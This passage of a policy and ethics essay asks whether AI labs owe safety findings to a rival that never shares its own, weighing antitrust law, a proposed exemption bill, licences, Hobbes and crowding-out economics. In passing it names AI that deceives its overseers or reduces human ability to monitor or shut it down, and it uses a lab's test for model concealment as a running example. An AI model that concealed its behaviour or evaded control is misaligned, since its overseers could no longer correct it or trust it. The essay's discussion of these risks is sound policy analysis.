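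Smaller developers have a different worry, the cost of certification. If it were $5m a year, a start-up that earns $50m would spend a tenth of its revenue on it, while a company that earns $50bn would spend 0.01%. If large customers then insisted on certified models, the founding companies would have made it harder for others to compete. Ehsan raises a similar concern about cross-testing, which two dominant labs could use to certify each other without making anyone much safer. An authority could reduce the problem by setting fees according to size and applying its strictest tests only to the most capable models.

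### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

Two senators, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, introduced this bill in July 2026 with two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party in each chamber. It would create an exemption from antitrust law for cooperation on six risks:

- A hostile state or a company it controls steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
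- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile state.

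A's test for concealment falls under the risk of losing control, which expressly covers deceptive activity. A method that only stops a model from giving customers wrong answers would probably fall outside the exemption.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect companies that share information or assistance, including software and staff. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided the companies first tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict. The sponsors' summary, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, mentions advance notice for "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits, so a company could share a hazard warning immediately.

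A company could still be sued, but it could raise the exemption as a defence. It would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with one of the six risks. The purpose would count as exclusive only if any other purposes made up no more than an insubstantial part of the action. Recipients would also have to use what they received for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

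The provision on sharing would not protect price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotting or exchanging information on prices or costs. A court could order even companies that had proved their good faith to stop cooperating if the government showed that their cooperation was likely to increase the covered risks overall. This might apply to an exchange of safety methods that led labs to release much more dangerous models.

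### Whether the bill allows a reciprocity condition

The bill neither requires nor forbids asking for something in return. It protects companies that "provide or exchange" information, so A could give C a finding for nothing or swap it for one of C's. If A asks for a safety finding in exchange, both disclosures serve the purpose that the exemption protects.

A request for money is riskier. Suppose A offers C the test for concealment for $50m. A would have to prove that earning the $50m was at most an insubstantial part of its purpose, which would be easier if the price only covered its costs. But A might then have to show C those costs, and the bill doesn't protect exchanges of cost information. An independent accountant could check the figure and tell C only that it was fair.

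A could also ask C to promise not to use the test as grounds for an earlier release. That would be an agreement to limit a release, so the two labs would need to notify the Justice Department. They would also need a convincing answer to anyone who suspected that A simply wanted to delay C's product.

The bill could make free-riding easier to recognise. C can now say that its lawyers won't let it share, and this may be true. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' fear of antitrust claims as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, arguing that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If C kept taking findings under the new law but sent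 none, A would have better grounds for calling C unfair.

Congress had not created an antitrust exemption for AI companies by late September. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill, before negotiations on the bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The defence bill is an attractive route because Congress treats it as one it must pass. But officials were still debating that month whether AI companies needed an exemption at all.

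In October, one of the bill's sponsors and one of its cosponsors introduced a more modest measure. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to develop voluntary standards for protecting AI models. The institute would publish them on its website, so any lab could use them without contributing.

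### Why refusing together is legally riskier than refusing alone

If A decides by itself not to share with C, it usually faces little risk under US antitrust law, because the main provision covers only agreements between companies. Courts generally let businesses choose whom they deal with. The exceptions mostly concern companies with monopoly power, and courts apply them sparingly.

The legal position changes if A and B agree that neither will share with C until it contributes. Two competitors are then acting together to disadvantage a third, which lawyers call a group boycott. But this is also the threat most likely to work, because C loses too little to give in when only one of them cuts it off.

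In 1945, the US Supreme Court held that the Associated Press's rules broke antitrust law. The AP was a cooperative of newspapers that shared their reporting. Its rules stopped members from selling news to outsiders and made it much harder for a newspaper to join if it competed with an existing member. A safety forum would invite the same objection if a member could keep its own competitors out.

Groups can still have rules, and the Supreme Court recognised in 1985 that a cooperative needs reasonable ones to work properly. The case involved a cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member. The Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal. The expelled shop would first have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete.

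A forum of labs should be legally safer if any developer can join on the same terms, the terms define in advance what counts as a contribution, and an excluded member can rejoin by making the contributions it missed. It would be harder to defend in court if its members were the largest companies in the industry and had findings that every competitor needed. Exclusion would then protect their market position as well as punish free-riding, and a court would have trouble telling which they intended.

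The proposed Act would help A and B little. Its exemption for sharing doesn't permit boycotts, and the bill doesn't define "boycott", so they would have to argue their case under existing law. They could avoid much of the problem by each deciding what to ask of C without discussing it, but that would make it harder to apply the pressure C would notice most.

### Officials who doubt that labs need an exemption

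Several current and former officials quoted in a legal commentary on Mondaq think existing law already leaves room for safety work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said labs with a specific concern could have a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, so there is nothing to exempt.

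There is a precedent in computer security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if they left out prices, costs and business plans. According to the commentary, similar guidance could work for flaws in AI models, incident reports and defensive techniques. The commentary expresses more doubt about agreements on release dates or the pace of development, because each company can slow down on its own and a joint slowdown limits what customers can buy.

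Supporters of the bill answer that guidance from two federal agencies doesn't stop customers, competitors or states from suing. Congress still passed a law protecting the sharing of cyber threat information after the 2014 statement, and a Just Security article treats this as evidence that guidance wasn't enough. The article adds that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and that a formal opinion from either agency often takes months. It isn't a neutral source, since its writers' institute had drafted its own proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

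The fear of private lawsuits has some basis. SBS News reports that paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action on 20 September, eight days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. Winning plaintiffs in US antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Suppose A gains $30m a year by exchanging packages with C. If A's lawyers see a 3% chance each year that the exchange will lead to a $1bn judgment, the expected cost is also $30m a year. A cautious lab could therefore refuse to share even if it thought it would almost certainly win.

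Both sides could be right about different kinds of cooperation. Existing law is probably adequate for a single hazard warning sent from A to C, and A's lawyers might need only clear guidance. The Forum's director asked Congress for such guidance without endorsing any bill. An agreement to slow development together is much harder to fit within present law. The Mondaq commentary does not deal directly with a forum that excludes members for failing to contribute, although it advises companies to consider the effects on those they leave out.

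### Licences that ask for a return

Software developers have given work away on conditions for decades. Some use "copyleft" licences, the best known being the GNU General Public License, first published in 1989. Anyone may use, copy and change the program without paying. But people who pass on a changed version must also pass on its source code under the same licence, so that others can build on their improvements.

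Suppose A releases the software for its concealment test under this licence, and C improves the software and runs it on its own models. C owes A nothing, because C must publish its source code only if it distributes the program. A stricter version, the GNU Affero General Public License, also covers people who let others use a changed program over a network, but it doesn't apply to C if only C's own engineers use the test. Copyleft works best for programs that companies distribute or offer to customers, and a lab doesn't need to do either with a safety test.

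A could write a new licence that required every user to publish its improvements and test results, even if it used the software only in private. This would give A a more useful return, but breaches would be hard to detect, as would any finding that C keeps to itself. The licence would also have to exempt results that would help an attacker.

Tesla used a different sort of condition in 2014, when it promised not to start patent lawsuits against anyone who used its technology "in good faith". It later explained that, among other things, a company acting in good faith could not bring intellectual property claims against Tesla, enforce patents against others over electric vehicle technology, challenge Tesla's patents, or sell imitations of its products. Tesla did not ask other carmakers to contribute inventions of their own.

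If A patented its concealment test and made the same promise, C could use the test forever, publish nothing and still be acting in good faith. A would gain some protection from lawsuits. A could redefine good faith to require sharing safety findings, but patents often take two years or more to obtain, and the race between labs may not last that long. A would also need patents in every country where its rivals work, and US courts might reject a patent on a testing method as too abstract.

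Enforcement is also a problem for both kinds of licence. If C breaks the terms, the usual threat is a court order to stop using the work. For a film or a car part, that harms mainly the user. For a safety test, it would again put the public in more danger, because C's model would be less well tested. A licence for a safety method should let A claim money from a user who breaks the terms, but let that user keep running the test.

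None of these licences can bind someone who takes only the idea. Copyright protects only A's code and the wording of its papers, so C may read how the test works and write its own version. A patent also covers independent versions of the same invention, but A can't patent the fact that certain prompts disable C's safeguards. Trade secret law protects information only while it stays secret.

A contract can require C to give something in return even for a bare idea, as long as C signs before hearing it. A could describe what a safety test achieves, agree with C on a price or a finding in exchange, and only then explain how the test works. Hazard warnings can't wait for such a negotiation, so the two labs would do better to sign a standing agreement before either has anything to warn about. Each would promise to send warnings at once and settle any claim for costs afterwards.

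## Whether the duty lasts when a rival never reciprocates

Suppose C has used A's findings for five years, has shared none of its own, and shows no sign of changing. A has spent $250m on sharing with C alone, and C has received findings worth $400m from A.

A can't justify a sixth package by what it hopes to get back. Suppose A initially thought there was an even chance that C was just slow to start, and that a slow starter has a 30% chance of beginning to share in any given year. After five years without a finding from C, A should put the chance that C is a slow starter at about 14%, and the chance that C will start sharing next year at about 4%. Even if C then shared for five years, A's expected return would be only about $17m, while the next package costs $50m.

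But if C will never change, A also loses one of its reasons for withholding, since withholding won't make C share. Withholding might still discourage B from copying C.

The duty to share with C might lapse, stay the same size, or grow. The table shows what each view would cost A over five years, leaving out what A gains when its rivals' systems become safer. In the last row, A and B split the $100m a year that C should have spent.

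| View of A's duty after C's default | A spends over five years | A receives from B | A's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lapses towards C, and A shares only with B | $250m | $400m | +$150m |
| It continues but does not grow | $500m | $400m | −$100m |
| It continues and grows | $750m | $400m | −$350m |

### The case for letting the duty lapse

The classic argument for this view is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). His "laws of nature" are rules, such as keeping agreements, that allow people to live in peace. He held that people must always want others to follow these laws, but need to act on them only when it is safe, which requires some assurance that others will do the same. Someone who keeps his promises when nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others" and brings about his own ruin, which defeats the purpose of rules meant to keep people alive.

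In 1986 the philosopher Gregory Kavka summed up Hobbes's morality as a "copper rule", which is to treat others as they treat you. The golden rule is to treat others as you would like to be treated, even if they have never treated you well. Under the copper rule, A should go on sharing with B but owes C nothing.

For labs, the best version of this argument is that careless labs may outlast careful ones. C saves $500m over five years by not sharing, which it can spend on competing with A. If careful labs keep paying for safety while careless ones keep the savings, the careless labs may end up with the customers, the best researchers and the most capable systems, and A's generosity would then have put the public in more danger.

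However, Hobbes excused people from keeping rules when doing so would ruin them, and A is nowhere near ruin. If A is worth $500bn, the $250m it has spent on C is 0.05% of its value. Hobbes also had in mind a situation where no one else keeps the rules, whereas B has kept them for five years. His argument would apply much better to a lab worth $1bn, which would have given up a quarter of its value by spending the same amount.

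The copper rule has a different weakness in that it covers how A should treat C, but not how A should treat C's users, who have done nothing to A. Hobbes excuses a man from laying down his weapons in front of an armed enemy because that would expose him to attack. But when A warns C that certain prompts disable its safeguards, A gives up almost none of its own protection, and most of the people it protects aren't its enemies.

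### The case for a duty that continues

Caney's *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (2016) offers a useful way to compare the three views. If everyone did their duty, the people at risk would get the protection they are entitled to, and those with duties would share the work justly. Once somebody defaults, either some people get less protection than they should, or some of those who comply must do more than their just share. Caney calls this a "shortfall of justice" and asks who should bear it.

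If A's duty to C lapses, the people at risk lose both the protection C's findings would have provided and the benefit A's findings would have brought to C's systems. If the duty continues but doesn't grow, they lose only the protection from C's findings. If it grows, A and B bear part of that loss too.

This is a strong reason to reject the view that the duty lapses. C caused the shortfall, and A is better able to carry part of it than people who may never have heard of either lab. In *Non-Ideal Climate Justice*, Brandstedt (2017) describes a similar argument by Dominic Roser and Christian Seidel. They accept that it is unfair to make compliers take on extra burdens, but they consider it a much worse injustice to let great harm fall on third parties. Their argument is about extra burdens, so it applies even more clearly to A's original share.

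Murphy's compliance condition and the objections to it bear on whether A must also do C's work. It is harder to require this of A once C has defaulted for five years, because by then A and B are permanently supplying work that C no longer expects to do, rather than stepping in during an emergency. Brandstedt warns that extra burdens could exhaust compliers' motivation, so that they stop doing even their original share. A duty that grows with each default may therefore protect the public less than a fixed one.

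The people at risk can still expect more from A when something urgent happens and nobody else can help. But A doesn't have to run C's safety research indefinitely.

### When the total cost matters

In 2004, Cullity distinguished two ways to judge whether a sacrifice to help the poor is too great. If A takes an iterative approach, it considers each new sacrifice by itself, so it asks only whether $50m is too much for this year's protection. If A takes an aggregative approach, it also counts the sacrifices it has already made.

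The iterative approach could require A to give forever, because any single $50m looks small next to the danger. Under the aggregative approach, A can say at some point that it has done enough. But that approach needs a limit, and it would be odd to set the same one for a company worth $500bn as for one worth $1bn. Even a company that has reached its limit on sharing costly methods can still spare an afternoon to work on a warning.

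The total matters most if it threatens A's ability to do safety research at all. Suppose $20m of the $50m is staff time, as in the earlier example, and A's 300 safety researchers cost $1m each a year. Sharing with C then takes the time of 20 researchers. Over five years, that is 100 researcher-years, or a third of a year's work by the whole team.

A year's findings are worth $80m to each lab that uses them, so the research A gave up would have been worth about $27m to each lab, or $80m to all three. By sharing its existing findings with C instead, A provided $400m in value. On these figures, a lab that wants to make AI safer should spend the time sharing its findings. A lab with only 30 researchers would have to check the figures more carefully, especially if its findings took almost as long to write up as A's.

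A's lost lead is a bigger worry, because the loss can grow each year as C gets stronger. If sharing with C costs A $50m in the first year and $10m more each year after that, the five-year total is $350m, compared with $250m if the yearly cost stayed the same, and the sixth package costs $100m. If this starts to reduce the income that pays for A's safety team, A has a good reason to share less. But it should first stop sharing methods that help C win customers, not warnings.

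### Whether free findings lead C to do less itself

Economists call it moral hazard when protection from a cost makes someone less careful to avoid it. A's generosity could have this effect on C. Suppose C already does some private safety research, and a dollar's worth of A's findings improves C's systems as much as a dollar of C's own research. If A shares findings worth $80m and C then cuts $60m from its research, C's systems benefit from only $20m more research than before. If C cuts the full $80m, its systems are no safer, and A has only saved its rival $80m.

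Economists call this crowding-out, and much of their work on it goes back to *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In its model, people divide their money between private consumption and a public good, and care about the total amount of the public good regardless of who pays for it. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists the results that startled economists, including that if a government taxes donors to a public good and spends the money on the same good, the donors cut their own giving by the full amount of the tax.

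A's gift to C is a little different, because C hasn't paid for it. C is in effect richer by $80m, and the result depends on what it does with the gain. Write t for the worth of A's findings, r for the value of C's own safety research beforehand, and α for the fraction of any extra money that C would choose to spend on safety. C would like to cut its research by (1 − α) × t, but can't cut more than it does. The safety added is therefore

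t − (the smaller of r and (1 − α) × t).

| C's own safety research before A shares | Part of a gain C would spend on safety | C's cut | Safety added by $80m of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 25% | $60m | $20m |
| $100m | 0 | $80m | 0 |
| $30m | 25% | $30m | $50m |
| 0 | 25% | 0 | $80m |

The last row shows that the objection is weakest against the worst offender, a lab that does no safety research of its own. If C is such a lab, it has no research to cut, so A's findings add their full value. The objection is much stronger if C does plenty of research and keeps it secret. But A can't adopt a policy of sharing only with labs that do no safety research, since that would give the others a reason to stop doing theirs.

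Crowding-out can remove most of the case for sharing a method. Suppose a method is worth $200m to the public, but C responds by cutting its own work, which cancels three-quarters of the benefit. That leaves $50m, about what it costs A to share the method.

Sharing can even do harm. Barbieri and Malueg extended the model to contributors with private information and found that people may cut their contributions by more than someone else provides. If C responded similarly, its systems would be less safe than before A shared.

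### What experiments show and what labs would have to measure

Economists usually find that crowding-out is incomplete. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put 108 economics students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens to keep or put into a group investment. He set the payoffs so that students who cared only about their own earnings should each invest three tokens. In some sessions he made two of the tokens compulsory, as a kind of tax, so these students should have volunteered only one more.

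They volunteered more than that. Average investment was 0.57 tokens higher with the tax than without it, so students offset about 71.5% of the tax. In the last round with each group, when they had no later round with the same partners to think about, they offset 84%.

Andreoni also cites studies of real donations, in which the effect was much smaller. Government grants reduced private giving to charity by about 5% of the grant in one study and 28% in another, and giving to public radio by roughly 13%. $80m of findings would add about $23m of safety if C responded like the students, and between $58m and $76m if it responded like the donors.

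It is hard to know which figure better fits a lab. Andreoni suggests that people get some private satisfaction from giving, which makes them reluctant to let the government do it for them. A company that has shared nothing for five years probably doesn't get this satisfaction. But C's own safety research may help it recruit staff and reassure regulators, which A's findings can't do.

To find out, someone would have to measure C's safety staff, spending and computing power before and after it receives A's findings, and estimate what C would have done without them. A could share methods on one subject but not yet on another, then compare how C's work on the two subjects changed. It would also matter what C's researchers worked on next. If they moved from studying concealment to a safety problem nobody was studying, C's systems could be safer even though it had cut the work A replaced. If they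 moved to capabilities research, A's findings would have helped C build more capable models faster. The most useful evidence would be whether C's models fail less often. A can't see most of this from outside, so C would have to give an auditor access.

A could also try to prevent crowding-out by asking C to keep spending at least as much on its own safety research as before. This isn't a reciprocity condition, since A gets nothing back. A could go further and offer C more methods as C increased its own research. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe later results that support the idea. In a model with two contributors, both can gain if each subsidises the other's contributions, and small matching grants always help when everyone already contributes.

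Moral hazard matters much less for hazard warnings. C might test its models less if it expects A to find the flaws, so A could reasonably refuse to do C's testing for it. But once A has found a flaw, that flaw endangers C's users whether or not a warning would lead C to spend less on testing.

### Responses short of silence

Caney's list of possible responses to non-compliance was written for climate change, but most of them have a counterpart among labs.

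| Response in Caney's list | Example from climate policy | What A might do about C |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for a lower target | Accept more warming | Accept that C's systems will stay more dangerous |
| Reassign the work | Others cut emissions further | Do research that C should have done |
| Allow harm to third parties | Build a dam that displaces people | Withhold a method, leaving C's users less safe |
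| Let victims impose burdens on defaulters | Take over low-carbon technology | Stop giving C optional help |
| Relax other moral ideals | Flood a place of great natural value | Reveal what C said in confidence |
| Change the incentives | Subsidise clean technology | Charge C, publicise its default or support a law |

The low-carbon technology example is Brandstedt's. Caney denies that any one response is right for everybody, because agents differ in what they can do and how much it would burden them. He thinks it would be implausible to ask a Bangladeshi villager to cut emissions further because others haven't, but that it may be right to ask a wealthy American to do so. Similarly, a large lab can bear burdens that would cripple a small one.

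A should keep sending hazard warnings because they cost little, even over many years. Fifty warnings in five years, at two days' work each, would take one researcher less than half a year and cost under $500,000, compared with the $250m A has spent on sharing whole packages. The main objection is that C gets free testing and learns that the testing will continue even if it defaults. A can limit this by reporting hazards it happens to find without promising to search C's models for more.

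Optional help is the easiest thing for A to stop. C bears most of the loss, and A can resume helping whenever C starts contributing. But without that help, C may install safety tools badly or not at all. A also loses a source of information, since its engineers learn how careful C is by working with C's staff.

Charging for methods may be the best response to a rival that has money but won't share research. At $50m a package, C would still gain more than it paid. C would also be unlikely to pay that much for a method it didn't plan to use. If C cuts its own research because buying A's is cheaper, it is at least paying for what it uses.

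C may refuse to pay, leaving its systems dangerous. When a method would protect many people, A should lower the price, even to nothing if the danger is great enough. C may then hold out for a discount by exaggerating how dangerous its systems are or how little it can afford. An independent adviser who could see C's systems and accounts would make this harder, but C would have to agree to the inspection.

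Publicising C's failure to reciprocate takes little effort and removes no one's protection. Customers might then choose another lab, and researchers might refuse to work for C. Collins (2023), in *Climate obligations and social norms*, argues that when governments do too little about climate change, affluent people who want to help should put particular effort into promoting social norms. Labs could similarly try to make it embarrassing to use everyone else's safety findings and share none.

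But A would be accusing a competitor without knowing what C has kept back, so few people would believe it. C might also respond by refusing A's warnings. Even an accurate accusation can lead conditional cooperators to contribute less. It would be better for a forum to publish what every member has contributed, in enough detail to show how useful it was. The forum shouldn't publish the flaws themselves until labs have fixed them.

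A could also press for a law that requires every lab to share certain findings. This is close to Hobbes's remedy, since he thought people could safely keep their agreements once a common power punished those who broke them. If C had to send warnings too, A would no longer be at a disadvantage for sending its own.

Legislators could fairly easily define a duty to report serious flaws, but a duty to share methods would be much harder to define because a lab can always claim that a method isn't ready or has no use elsewhere. A law also takes time to pass and may not apply to foreign labs. To spare small labs, A should argue for duties that depend on how dangerous a lab's systems are and how much it can contribute. Until such a law exists, supporting it doesn't excuse A from warning C.

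### Whether A must bring C into compliance

If A supports a law only because it wants C to do its part, A can stop whenever it loses interest. But A may have a duty to get C to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* distinguishes first-order responsibilities, such as cutting emissions, from second-order responsibilities to see that others carry out theirs. The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps calls similar duties "promotional duties". Her examples for individuals include campaigning, signing petitions and giving money to environmental organisations.

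The case for such a duty is stronger for A than for most citizens. Philosophers have disagreed about whether one person's vote or emissions make enough difference to create a duty. A doesn't have this excuse, because it is one of only three labs. It can propose forum rules, give evidence to legislators and offer C a contract. If C began sharing, its research could reveal dangers that A would never find by itself, however hard it worked. Brandstedt describes a related argument by Aaron Maltais, who thinks economically powerful states should act first on climate change, even if this leaves them somewhat worse off, to make wider cooperation politically possible.

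A duty to make a reasonable effort is much easier to defend than a duty to succeed. A isn't C's supervisor and has no right to inspect it. A is also a competitor, so it will be tempted to call any burden on C a safety measure. And if A spends so much on lobbying that it cuts its own research, the public may lose more than it gains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests first working out why people don't comply. If C's lawyers fear antitrust claims, A could help get clear guidance from the authorities. If C has too few researchers to write up its findings, A could suggest a short report that takes a day. If C simply prefers to keep the money, neither will help, and A should put its effort into price, publicity and law.

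Even someone who doubts that A must promote compliance should accept that A mustn't obstruct it. The encyclopedia describes this as a negative second-order duty, and mentions fossil fuel companies that have tried to undermine action on climate change. A would violate a similar duty if it complained about C's free-riding while lobbying against a law requiring both to share, or if it wrote forum rules that C couldn't meet and then used C's failure as a reason to stop sharing.
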